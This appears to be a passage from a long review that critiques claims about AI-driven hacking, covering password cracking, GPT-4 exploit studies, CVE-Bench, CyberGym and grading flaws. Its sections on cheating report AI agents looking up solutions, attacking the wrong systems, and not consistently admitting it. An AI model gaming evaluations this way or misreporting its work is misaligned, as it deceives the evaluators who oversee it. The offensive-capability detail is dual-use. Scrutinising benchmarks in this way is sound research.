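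Gosney also said that conventional methods crack about 80% of the passwords in such breaches within hours. By the company's own figures, PassGAN needed up to a month to reach 81%. Gosney's number is an expert's estimate, not the result of a controlled comparison, but a real leak provides similar evidence. Barker's *AI can crack your passwords (and other very old news)*, written for the password-manager company 1Password, reports that people using traditional methods cracked about 90% of the LinkedIn passwords in 72 hours. But an audit discussed in Schneier on Security's *Passwords Are Terrible (Surprising No One)* (2023) cracked only 21% of 85,944 hashes, so a percentage from one collection can't serve as a general measure of a tool.

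Conventional crackers also learn from leaked passwords, although 9to5Mac had described this as PassGAN's advantage over manual analysis. Gosney told Angwin, in an interview for the news site The Markup, that crackers had been "quite naive" before 2010 and that the RockYou leak gave them their best insight yet into how people construct passwords.

Ars Technica called PassGAN "mostly hype". The essay *Humans are insecure password generators* disputes this, arguing that the tool's developers were not trying to break into anyone's account. That is a reasonable defence of the 2017 research, but not of the 2023 report, which presented the tool as a threat to the reader's own password.

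Other experts also doubted the claim, though not always for good reasons. In TechNewsWorld's *Researchers Instantly Crack Simple Passwords With AI*, Robert Hughes of the security company RSA said that PassGAN was not significantly faster than the tools attackers already had, which is consistent with earlier and later tests. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro compared the method to a rainbow table, a precomputed table for turning hashes back into passwords. That comparison is wrong because PassGAN only generates guesses.

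Roger Grimes of KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, told TechNewsWorld that nobody had shown him a definitive test in which AI broke passwords faster than traditional methods. His criticism was fair for PassGAN but too broad for AI in general, since FLA later outperformed HashCat in a benchmark by Corrias and colleagues. They counted guesses rather than time, so whether AI is faster remains partly open.

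### The strength checker and the advice

The company's page invited readers to type in a password and see how long an AI would need to crack it. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, examined the checker's script and found that it bases its estimate only on the password's length and the types of character in it. "Password123" has 11 characters, with uppercase and lowercase letters and digits, so the company's table lists a cracking time of 38 years. A cracker with a word list and a few rules would try it almost immediately. The checker also underestimates how long some random passwords would last. Eight random lowercase letters would last about five seconds at the speed the table implies, but Hive estimates that cracking them would take about two weeks and $3,400 in rented graphics cards if the site uses bcrypt with 1,024 rounds.

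ISACA nevertheless used the checker's times to work out how long a password should be to stay uncracked until it is replaced after 90 days. The answer was 18 characters for digits alone and 10 for a mixture of letters and digits. These lengths hold only for randomly generated passwords, and only if the site's hash is as fast as the one the checker's times are based on.

Home Security Heroes told readers to change their passwords regularly, and Android Authority, ZDNET and others repeated the advice. Kerai recommended a change every six months. The company's numbers give little support for this. If an attacker can crack a stolen password in a minute, changing it six months later leaves the account exposed for most of that time, and if cracking takes centuries, the change adds no useful protection against it. A routine change can shut out an unnoticed intruder, but only if the new password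 is hard to guess from the old one. Intercede, a company that sells login technology, notes that people who must change a password often just add a number or symbol to the end.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already advised organisations against routine password changes when the 2023 report came out. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) prohibits services that follow it from requiring periodic changes, but they must force a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. They also must not require a mixture of character types. Passwords must have at least 15 characters when they are the only means of logging in, and at least eight when the user also needs a second means, such as a code from a separate device.

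The company's recommendation of at least 15 characters matches the NIST minimum, and it was right to warn against using the same password on several sites. However, its checker did not compare passwords with known ones. NIST requires services to check each new password against a blocklist of common and compromised passwords and reject any that match, which would exclude many of the passwords in the company's test. It also requires services to allow password managers, which can generate and store a long random password for every site. PassGAN's training gives it no advantage against random passwords, because they contain no human habits for it to learn.

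### The claim returns

Messente's *Your password might be strong, but is it AI-strong?* (2025) made a similar claim, reporting that an "AI-powered password cracker" could break 85.6% of 14.2 million common passwords in under ten seconds. Like the Home Security Heroes report, it included a table of cracking times by password length and character type.

Hive's 2026 report describes a more modest way AI helps password crackers. Its staff rented two machines with eight graphics cards each and divided the guesses between them, reaching 138,675 guesses per second against bcrypt with 1,024 rounds, 24% faster than the previous year's set-up. AI-written scripts made it much easier, according to Hive, to connect the machines and run them together, but AI did not make the cards themselves faster.

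## 2024: the claim that GPT-4 could exploit 87% of known flaws

In April 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign reported that an agent built on GPT-4 had exploited 87% of a set of 15 known vulnerabilities. Nine other language models and two conventional security tools exploited none of them. The researchers counted a vulnerability as exploited if the agent succeeded at least once in five attempts. They also let the agent search the web, where exploits for most of the vulnerabilities were already available. The study therefore can't show whether GPT-4 wrote the exploits or found them online.

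News coverage left out most of this. IBM's *ChatGPT 4 can exploit 87% of one-day vulnerabilities* generalized in its headline from 15 flaws to all one-day flaws, and claimed that GPT-4 could exploit them "87% of the time", though its success rate per attempt was 40%. ITPro's *AI’s use as a hacking tool has been overhyped* drew the opposite conclusion from the same study, noting that GPT-4 was the only model to succeed. But it also credited GPT-4 with writing the exploits, and the study leaves open whether it did.

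### Fifteen flaws and five attempts

Most of the flaws were in web software. The others included one in a program for managing containers (isolated environments for running software) and one in a Python library. Their official severity ratings ranged from medium to critical. The researchers set up the vulnerable software on isolated systems and gave the agent a description of each flaw, usually taken from its CVE entry. GPT-4 could use a terminal, a browser, search results and a code interpreter, and create and edit files. The agent was only 91 lines of code. Its instructions, about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, encouraged it to be creative and not to give up.

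GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws. It made five attempts at each flaw, and about 30 of the 75 runs (40%) succeeded.

The 87% is imprecise because it comes from only 15 flaws, of which the agent exploited 13. The 95% confidence interval is about 62% to 96%, and even that is valid only if the 15 were a random sample of known flaws, which they weren't. The researchers included only flaws that were in open-source software and that they could reproduce. They said vague CVE entries were one reason they couldn't reproduce others. This selection probably favoured flaws with good public documentation, which would also have helped the agent.

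When the researchers withheld the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited one flaw out of 15, or 7%. They concluded that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it. Their results fit this conclusion poorly, because GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of those 15 cases but exploited only one of them.

The researchers also reported a 55.6% identification rate for flaws published after GPT-4's training data ended. They counted 11 such flaws, but no whole number out of 11 gives 55.6%, and the closest, six, gives 54.5%. Five out of nine would fit, so either the rate or the count is wrong, or the researchers left out two flaws without explaining why.

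### The scanners and the $25 expert

The two conventional tools were ZAP, which tests websites for common types of flaw, and Metasploit, a library of ready-made exploits that a human operator chooses from. Neither was built to read a description of a flaw and exploit it unaided, and the researchers could not run the tools on some of the 15 flaws. Their 0% success rate is therefore a poor baseline. A better one would have been a person using the same tools for the same amount of time, or a specialised tool for each type of flaw.

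The security researcher Chris Rohlf had already raised this problem in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, a review of the same group's previous paper, in which a GPT-4 agent broke into practice websites. Rohlf (2024) pointed out that a tool called sqlmap had long automated SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a website's input. The Illinois researchers had not compared their agent with sqlmap. Their agent exploited 11 of 15 practice flaws. When they tried it on about 50 real websites, chosen for looking old and poorly maintained, it found one flaw, which exposed no personal data.

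The one-day study also compared costs. A run cost $3.52 on average, so at a 40% success rate each successful run cost

$3.52 ÷ 0.40 = $8.80.

The researchers compared this $8.80 with $25 for a human expert, assuming half an hour of work at $50 an hour, which made the agent 2.8 times cheaper. But the $8.80 figure counts repeated successes on the same flaw separately. All 75 runs would cost $264, or about $20 for each of the 13 flaws exploited. An attacker who stopped after the first success on each flaw would pay less.

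The $25 estimate is even weaker, because the researchers didn't time any experts. For a later benchmark, the same group needed 5 to 24 hours per flaw to set up the software and reproduce an exploit, which would cost $250 to $1,200 at the same hourly rate. Much of that time may have gone into installing the software, so this range can't directly replace the half-hour estimate. But it shows that the comparison depends heavily on what the human has to do and whether a working exploit is already available.

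### Written or retrieved

In April 2024, soon after the one-day study appeared, Rohlf (2024) examined it in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the 15 flaws. The US government's National Vulnerability Database linked to them, and most were only a few lines long. A diagram in the study showed that the agent received web search results, so it could have looked up a flaw's description, found the published exploit and run it with small changes. Koshy (2024), in *Excellent piece by Chris Rohlf*, recommended the critique to the security professionals on the Dailydave mailing list the day after it appeared.

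This would also explain the fall from 87% to 7%, since an agent needs the description to choose what to search for. But the same fall would occur if GPT-4 had written the exploits itself and needed the description to locate the flaws. Removing the description takes away both kinds of help, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

GPT-4 exploited some flaws published after its training data ended, and the Illinois researchers took this as evidence that it could write code to exploit flaws it had never seen. The dates make it unlikely that GPT-4 had memorised those exploits in training, but it could still have copied them from the web during the test.

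Rohlf gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, without web access. GPT-4 failed because the description left out a detail that the exploit needed and that the public examples supplied. This only weakly supports the retrieval explanation, because Rohlf tested just one flaw and did not report how many attempts GPT-4 had or whether it could experiment on a running copy of the software, as the Illinois agent could.

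The counts also limit how much retrieval can explain. GPT-4 exploited 13 flaws and Rohlf found public exploits for 11, so at least two of its successes were on flaws for which Rohlf found none. Public exploits for those flaws may have existed somewhere Rohlf didn't look, and a detailed write-up can be nearly as useful as finished code. Still, the figures don't support the view that GPT-4 only copied. One of the flaws involved the timing of orders in an online shop. To exploit it, the agent had to place a test order, note the form's fields, and write and run a program that used them. Even with a published example, it would have needed to adapt the attack to that shop.

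The Illinois researchers did not release the agent's code, its instructions or the records of its runs, which would have shown what pages it opened. They told OpenAI about their findings before publication, and OpenAI asked them not to publish the instructions, which they offered to share on request. They also argued that withholding such details was normal in work that could help attackers.

Rohlf accepted that this was their decision but thought publication would have put nobody at risk, since we should assume attackers already have similar tools. Releasing a working agent could plausibly carry some risk, but a table showing which runs had opened a page containing an exploit seems unlikely to carry much, and it would have answered the main question.

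Other experts doubted the word "autonomously". Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology told Gregory (2024), in an interview for IBM, that he saw language models as a "co-pilot for hacking" that needs human instructions and feedback. He wondered whether the study meant that no human had intervened. In the study, people chose the targets, set up the software and supplied the descriptions, but the agent then chose its own steps.

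Arguably, the source of the exploit matters little, because an agent that can find a published exploit, adapt it and run it would save an attacker time. Rohlf accepted that this was a legitimate use of GPT-4 but called it automation, for which attackers already had many tools. The disagreement is partly about what the 87% measures. The study is informative about whether a model can carry out known attacks with web access, but as a test of exploit development it lacks a necessary control, the same agent with the descriptions but without web search.

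Rohlf argues that the study "does not prove or demonstrate" that GPT-4 can generate exploits automatically. The critique's title makes a stronger claim, that language-model agents cannot exploit one-day flaws, which neither the argument nor Rohlf's single informal test establishes.

### What "zero-day" meant in the follow-up

The Illinois researchers do not appear to have answered Rohlf directly. The nearest thing to a reply is a control in their next study, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2026), which they first released in 2024 and published at a conference in March 2026. The researchers write that they manually made sure the agents did not look up the vulnerabilities with search engines or by other means.

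All 14 flaws in this study had public CVE numbers, published between February and May 2024. They were zero-days only in the sense that the researchers withheld the descriptions from the agents and chose flaws published after GPT-4's stated training cutoff. The agents had to find a flaw on a website known to contain one, which is harder than working from a description. The result is not a count of previously unknown flaws, though a reader might assume from the title that it is.

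Zhu and colleagues divided the work among several agents. A planner explored the website, and a manager passed tasks to specialists, each equipped for one kind of attack and given five or six documents about it. The researchers chose this design because a single agent tended to pursue one idea for too long and had trouble switching to another.

The team of agents exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts and succeeded in 18% of individual runs. These percentages appear to be rounded down from 6 of 14 flaws and 13 of 70 runs. The ratios Zhu and colleagues report imply that a single agent exploited about three flaws without descriptions and about 11 with them. The difference between three flaws and six could easily be due to chance in such a small sample. The difference in successful runs, 13 against about three, is better evidence that the team helped, although repeated runs on the same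 flaw aren't independent.

A flaw in alf.io, a ticket-reservation system, shows how much a description can help. GPT-4 exploited it in the one-day study. Rohlf noted that the exploit seemed to consist of requesting a certain web address and reading a key from the reply. The team of agents failed on this flaw because nothing on the website mentioned the address. Anyone who had read about the flaw could exploit it with almost no skill, so GPT-4's earlier success is weak evidence of its ability to write exploits.

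In another case, an agent exploited a different flaw from the one in the CVE entry, and a later run found the listed one. This is modest evidence that GPT-4 could find and exploit simple web flaws without following published instructions.

The cost comparison also changed. Each run cost $4.39, or $24.40 per success. Zhu and colleagues assumed that a human expert would need an hour and a half to explore a website. This raised the human cost to $75, 3.1 times the agents' cost per success. With the earlier half-hour estimate, the two costs would have been almost equal. Exploring a website does take longer than following a description, but as in the first study, the agents' cost advantage depends on an unmeasured estimate of human time.

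### CVE-Bench

The group's next test, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), was larger, with 40 flaws in free, open-source web applications. All the flaws were rated critical and published between 1 May and 14 June 2024. The group released the data and code so other people could run the same tasks. They also reproduced an exploit for every flaw, so every task could be solved.

An agent succeeds in CVE-Bench if it achieves any one of eight goals: making the website stop responding, reading the server's files, creating a file on the server, reading the database, changing the database, logging in as the administrator, raising an ordinary user's privileges, or making the server send a request to a forbidden address. A program running beside the application checks whether the agent has achieved a goal. In the multi-agent study, the group had inspected the agents' records by hand.

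Each task has two versions. In the "one-day" version the agent receives the flaw's public description, and in the "zero-day" version it receives only the goals and basic information about the website.

The first scores were low. Zhu and colleagues tested three agent designs with GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, and allowed 30 steps per run. Their abstract gives the best result over five attempts as 13%, or about five of the 40 flaws. Other passages give 13% without descriptions of the flaws and 25% with descriptions. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the first scores as 10.0% and 12.5%, so the 25% is probably left over from an earlier draft.

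This was a steep fall from 87%, even though the agents could again have five attempts and a description of the flaw. The new flaws were all rated critical, but that rating reflects how much damage a flaw could do, not how hard its exploit is to write. The model, agents, step limit and scoring had also changed, so the fall can't be attributed to the loss of public exploits. Some of the new flaws also had published exploits, which Zhu and colleagues used as references when building the tasks. Still, the 87% success rate did not carry over to a larger set of flaws.

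Conventional tools contributed to some of the successes. The group's multi-agent system had access to sqlmap, and 68% of its successful exploits without descriptions consisted of reading the database. In one case, sqlmap found the flaw, and the planning agent told a specialist agent to attack it by hand. After twelve failed attempts, the specialist went back to sqlmap, which extracted the data. Zhu and colleagues did not report how many tasks a simple script running sqlmap could solve, so the baseline Rohlf had asked for in February 2024 was still missing.

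One of the other designs, a general-purpose agent called AutoGPT, did better without descriptions than with them. Its records showed that it sometimes found an easier flaw than the one described. On a payroll website, it was told about a flaw on one page but got in through the login form. The scoring program counted this as a success because the agent had achieved one of the eight goals. A CVE-Bench success therefore means that the agent broke into the application, if the scoring was right, but not necessarily through the listed flaw.

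### From 13% to 90%

By February 2026, the best reported score had risen to 90%, which Fan and colleagues list for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI reported in April that GPT-5.5 did slightly better than previous models, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported the same of the GPT-5.6 models in July. OpenAI's leading models now nearly saturate the benchmark.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 under conditions that were in some ways stricter than in 2025. The models received no description of the flaw and no source code, and OpenAI scored single attempts, not the best of five. In other ways the test was easier. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because of technical problems, and it used version 1.0 of CVE-Bench, which predates a set of grading fixes. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang report in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that these fixes cut agents' success rates by up to 32.5%.

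Other models did much worse. Fan and colleagues ran four openly available models on all 40 tasks of version 2.1. They compared a simple agent with CyberEvolver, which rewrites the agent's instructions and tools after each failure and has at most 16 runs per task. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | No description: 1 attempt | 16 attempts | CyberEvolver | With description: 1 attempt | 16 attempts | CyberEvolver |
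|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13.0 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 16.9 | 27.5 | 32.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 18.3 | 20.0 | 37.5 | 26.1 | 37.5 | 45.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.4 | 17.5 | 27.5 | 15.8 | 30.0 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.7 | 15.0 | 32.5 | 16.8 | 27.5 | 32.5 |

When the simple agent had no description of the flaw, 16 attempts scored only slightly higher than one. Changing the agent between attempts raised the score much more. The best score in the table is still half of GPT-5.3-Codex's. Part of that gap may come from the different versions of the benchmark, but "90% on CVE-Bench" doesn't show how well AI models in general perform.

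Descriptions also helped much less here than in 2024. With 16 attempts, they raised Kimi-K2.5's score from 20.0% to 37.5%, whereas GPT-4's had risen from 7% to 87%. The descriptions in the first study may have mainly led the agent to published exploits. It is equally possible that the newer flaws were harder to exploit even for an agent that knew about them.

Recall from training may explain the recent scores, because the CVE-Bench flaws became public in the spring of 2024. A newer model could recognise an old version of an application and remember what was wrong with it. The 90% score is good evidence that a model can break into these applications unaided, but weaker evidence that it could break into an application whose flaws nobody has written about. OpenAI uses the benchmark to measure consistency, and its security experts consider the flaws "relatively straightforward".

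### How Rohlf's wider conclusion has aged

Rohlf had also written that there was "still little evidence" that language models could discover or exploit complex or novel vulnerabilities. Rohlf called the idea that AI models were dangerous for cybersecurity "simply not true" of the models of the time, and claimed that they helped defenders orders of magnitude more than attackers, but gave no measurements.

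The statement about evidence was reasonable in April 2024 and consistent with the first CVE-Bench scores a year later, but it was out of date by 2026. Tests of exploit writing had by then become much harder than running a few published lines against a website. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox, and the model built working exploits for eight of the flaws they fixed without human help. A patch shows what the developers changed, but turning that into an exploit for a modern browser takes skilled work.

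*ExploitBench* tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI says the model receives the source code, a short description and the patch, but no working example of an attack. Models earn credit for each stage they reach, from triggering the flaw to running code of their choice. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%.

The model might have seen exploits for these public flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. GPT-6 Astra ran code of its choice far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. It also discovered two flaws outside the 20 and used them in an attack. OpenAI describes both as zero-days in the usual sense of the term, since it was still reporting them to the software's maintainers. Because nobody had yet disclosed these two flaws, the model could not have retrieved published exploits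 for them.

OpenAI ran these tests with special access, not the default configuration, but there is outside evidence of the ability. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in an up-to-date mobile device by taking apart its software. An app with permission only to read text messages could use the flaw to change or delete them. The model tested its exploit on its own data before using it on the target message.

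## 2024 to 2026: tests that scored models too low or too high

In the spring of 2024, researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind separately tested language models on hacking tasks, and both teams took the low scores as a sign that the models had little ability to exploit software. By the end of the year, other researchers had rerun the same tests, giving the models ordinary tools and several attempts, and reported much higher scores. From 2025, researchers also found that some tests had scored agents too high by giving them credit for attacks that never worked or for answers they had looked up.

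### Naptime and Meta's benchmark

Two parts of Meta's benchmark CyberSecEval 2 dealt with memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't touch. In "Buffer Overflow", the model had to make a small C++ program print a score that the program could not normally produce, and in "Advanced Memory Corruption", the model had to crash the program. Meta generated the programs for the benchmark, so the models could not have memorised solutions. The best scores were 0.05 and 0.24 respectively, where 1.00 means passing every test. Meta's researchers concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

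Each model had received a whole source file and had to reply with only the crashing input. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct a near miss, as a human tester would. In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, reran the two parts with a system called Naptime. It gave the model a code browser, a debugger, a way to run Python scripts and an automatic check of whether an input had worked. The model could take up to 16 steps per attempt. The top scores rose to 1.00 and 0.76.

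These new scores are the best of up to 20 attempts, whereas Meta's came from single attempts. Glazunov and Brand also published the figures needed for a fairer comparison, and the table shows them for GPT-4 Turbo, which got both top scores.

| Test | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer Overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
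| Advanced Memory Corruption | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| The same, without an unintended easy solution | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

In the Buffer Overflow part, the test setup accounted for most of the difference in scores. One attempt with Naptime scored far more than 20 attempts with Meta's prompt, and all the successes with Meta's prompt were partial solutions worth half a point.

The memory corruption result has several causes. Glazunov and Brand had added a tool that detects memory errors more reliably, and this alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score from 0.16 to the 0.32 in the table. Naptime then added only 0.04 on a single attempt, but it made further attempts raise the score much more. Some of the programs also had a crash that was far easier to trigger than the one Meta intended. Removing the easier crash cut GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.76 to 0.55 and left the best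 score of any model at 0.58, so the 0.76 was itself too high.

Naptime introduced reasoning, tools and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which helped most. Glazunov and Brand did test one small change separately, adding a sentence that told the model to find and exploit a vulnerability, which Meta's prompt had not mentioned. With that sentence, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

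Glazunov and Brand called the models' vulnerability research "admittedly rather basic", because every test program contained a flaw and it was always clear how to send the program input. They thought the tools still needed substantial progress before they could affect a security researcher's daily work, and they did not conclude that the models were dangerous.

### Four scores on a high-school contest

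DeepMind had tested Gemini 1.0 on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 capture-the-flag puzzles that *InterCode* (2023) took from picoCTF, a contest for high-school students. Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of the 81 puzzles DeepMind tried. GPT-4 had earlier solved 40 of 100, and EnIGMA, an agent with specially built interactive tools, later solved 72 of 100. In December 2024, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* reported that a much simpler agent had solved 81 of 85, or 95%. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues wrote the paper at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities.

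The four results come from different models and different selections of puzzles. Palisade left out 15 puzzles, mainly because they needed online resources that no longer existed, and gave its agent five attempts at each of the others. Counting the 15 as failures would lower its score to 81%, still higher than EnIGMA's. Palisade did not test Gemini 1.0, so its result can't show how much of DeepMind's low score was due to the set-up.

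A better comparison comes from Palisade's own experiments, which tested GPT-4o on the same 85 puzzles with different set-ups. With roughly the original set-up, it solved 43 puzzles in ten attempts. With Palisade's improvements, but without a separate planning step, it solved 78 in five attempts.

In the original set-up, the agent had ten turns and saw only its last five commands, with their output cut to 500 characters. Palisade gave it 30 turns, let it see its full history, and installed more of the usual security tools. It also had the agent write down its reasoning before each command (ReAct), which Turtayev and colleagues considered their most important improvement. Adding a planning step by a stronger model, o1-preview, let the agent solve three more puzzles.

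The team also changed one part of the final set-up at a time. The agent solved eight fewer puzzles when they returned to the original way of reading its commands, and four fewer when they cut its turns to ten. They did not remove ReAct in this series, so its share of the gain is uncertain. A more elaborate method that explored several lines of attack in parallel did no better.

Some of the 95% may come from memory. The agent occasionally submitted the answer to a different puzzle, which suggests it had seen some answers in training. When the researchers told an agent to submit answers without solving anything, it got nine right, though seven of those puzzles may have been easy. Discounting all nine would leave 72 successes, but memory could also have helped with others.

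### When a low score is an upper limit

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers can improve an agent cheaply. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a freely downloadable model, on 36 of the InterCode-CTF puzzles, and it solved 58% on average with one attempt at each. They then allowed eight hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36. The score rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline, to at least 81%.

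They tried five ways of spending the money: making more attempts, allowing more turns per attempt, having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure, training it on its own successes, and having it redesign the agent's workflow. None required a stronger model or expert advice. Rewriting the instructions worked best, but part of the gain came from comparing several attempts with a baseline of a single attempt.

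That comparison is fair for an attacker who can retry after failing, for example on a private copy of a program. A login page that locks the account after a few failures doesn't allow this. For such targets, Wei and colleagues compared only single attempts. In these cases, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, which takes more computing.

A genuine success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that it failed with the tools, instructions and limits it was given. A score is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability. It is also evidence of an upper bound if the evaluator has shown that a better set-up would not have helped. Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number of attempts and turns until the score stops rising, and publishing the evidence that it has stopped.

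Even then, the limit applies only to the methods the evaluator tried. In the Princeton experiments, extra attempts brought diminishing gains, but rewriting the instructions still raised scores. Naptime's figures weren't upper limits either, since doubling the number of steps from 16 to 32 raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's best-of-20 score on the memory corruption tests from 0.60 to 0.76. Meta therefore claimed more than its test could show when it used the phrase "in their present states."

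### Faults in the grading

A test score is a reliable lower bound on a model's ability only if the grading is sound. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. The checklist covers two main conditions: an agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure, and it should receive a pass only if it completed the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, seven violated the first condition and seven violated the second. On one test of airline customer service, a program that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, because those tasks were deliberately impossible and the grader checked only that nothing had changed.

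They also applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, the test of attacks on 40 web applications, and found two faults. One check counted an attack as successful if it left a trace in a log, even if the attack had failed, which inflated success rates by 32.5%. Another was meant to confirm that the agent had made a website contact a forbidden server, but the agent could pass by contacting that server itself. Fixing this lowered success rates by 10%.

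Zhu and colleagues give the larger correction in percentage points. It exceeds the 13% in CVE-Bench's original abstract, so it must come from other runs and can't simply be subtracted from the published result. The benchmark has also changed since, so a score is hard to interpret without the version number. According to Fan and colleagues, version 2.1 no longer counts uploading a file as a successful attack and instead requires the agent to run code on the server.

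### Agents that looked up the answers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used an AI tool to search the records of its earlier tests for cheating, and people checked each success the tool flagged. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluator has implemented it.

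Some of the cheating occurred on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from past competitions. Competitors had published solutions to many of the tasks, and agents with internet access sometimes found and submitted the answers. CAISI identified three such successes by GPT-5, one by o3 (an earlier OpenAI model), and none by nine other models. These four successes made up 0.3% of the records. The rate was 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents had produced the required effect, such as making a server stop responding, without using the intended flaw.

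Both rates are minimums because the search may have missed cases. The Cybench rate is too low to have changed the overall results much, but it could affect a close comparison between two models, since only the more capable models found answers this way.

The 2024 study behind the 87% claim did not determine whether GPT-4 had looked up exploits this way. CAISI's review shows that an evaluator with the full records can check for this.

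Unsuccessful cheating was much more common. All 14 models that CAISI checked for guessing tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, and none succeeded. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported similar behaviour in newer models. According to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it examined sometimes broke the rules of its hacking tests, for example by searching for solutions or attacking the wrong system. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

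These are rates of attempted cheating, so they don't mean that 14.1% of GPT-5.4's successes were false. AISI reviews the records by hand before publishing a capability result and knows of no successful cheating in its published results. Asking the models is not a reliable substitute for this review, because they did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

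It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no clear trend, but NIST cites an experiment in which more capable models generally cheated more often on deliberately impossible versions of common benchmarks. The two studies used different tasks and models, so both findings may be right.

Evaluators can cut off internet access to stop a model from looking up answers, but the test may then underestimate how much the model would help a real attacker. They therefore need to report separate scores for tests with and without internet access.

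### CyberGym's two-version check

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter check than a trace in a log. It contains 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects, all found by Google's automated testing service, OSS-Fuzz, and since repaired by the developers. In the main task, the agent receives a short description of a flaw and the source code from before the repair, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The grader runs this input on the program before and after the repair, and the agent passes if the input crashes only the flawed version. A plausible explanation without a working input therefore fails, as do most inputs that crash the program for an unrelated reason.

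The best score at launch was 11.9%, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the set-up probably kept scores down. The researchers switched off extended reasoning wherever they could to save money, even though extended reasoning raised scores by two to three percentage points in a smaller trial. o4-mini also often stopped for user confirmation. Four agent designs using the same model, GPT-4.1, each solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, but together they solved 18.5%. Scores later rose much higher, and GLM-5.3 passed 85.3% of the tasks in a run published in November 2026.

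Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, checked which flaws GLM-5.3's 1,286 passing inputs had actually triggered. They judged that 89 had triggered a flaw other than the intended one, and that the evidence for another 10 was insufficient. Excluding all 99 lowers the score to 78.8%. The two-version check misses such cases because the repaired version may fix several flaws. In a task based on the text-rendering library HarfBuzz, GLM-5.3 crashed the wrong part of the program but passed because the repaired version also fixed that flaw.

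Ding and Wu also found inconsistent materials in 338 of the tasks (22.4%). In 110 of these, the description and the repair both pointed to a different flaw from the one in the reference crash report, so an agent that followed its instructions could trigger a flaw other than the one in the report. Of the 234 passes on inconsistent tasks, 50 (21%) involved another flaw, compared with 39 of 1,052 (3.7%) on the rest. Correcting the materials would therefore reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

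The check can also reject correct answers. In 217 tasks the repair appears to be incomplete, so an input that triggers the intended flaw may crash both versions and be rejected. The 78.8% does not add back any successes lost this way. It is also an estimate, because an AI model made many of the judgements about which flaw an input had triggered. Ding and Wu say these judgements need independent confirmation. An input that triggers the wrong flaw shouldn't count as reproducing the described one, but it still demonstrates a real flaw and is evidence that the model can make vulnerable software fail.

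### Ten professionals and several agents on one network

A benchmark score doesn't show how an agent compares with a professional. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested both on a large university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each and asked them to work for at least ten hours. The professionals and agents had the same starting equipment and student-level accounts, and the scores for both covered at most ten hours of work.

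The researchers tested six existing agent set-ups and two versions of their own system, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns work to other models, and a separate module checks their findings. One version used GPT-5 throughout. The other used several models as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the assigned work. Each valid finding earned points for its technical difficulty and severity.

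| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Second-highest professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
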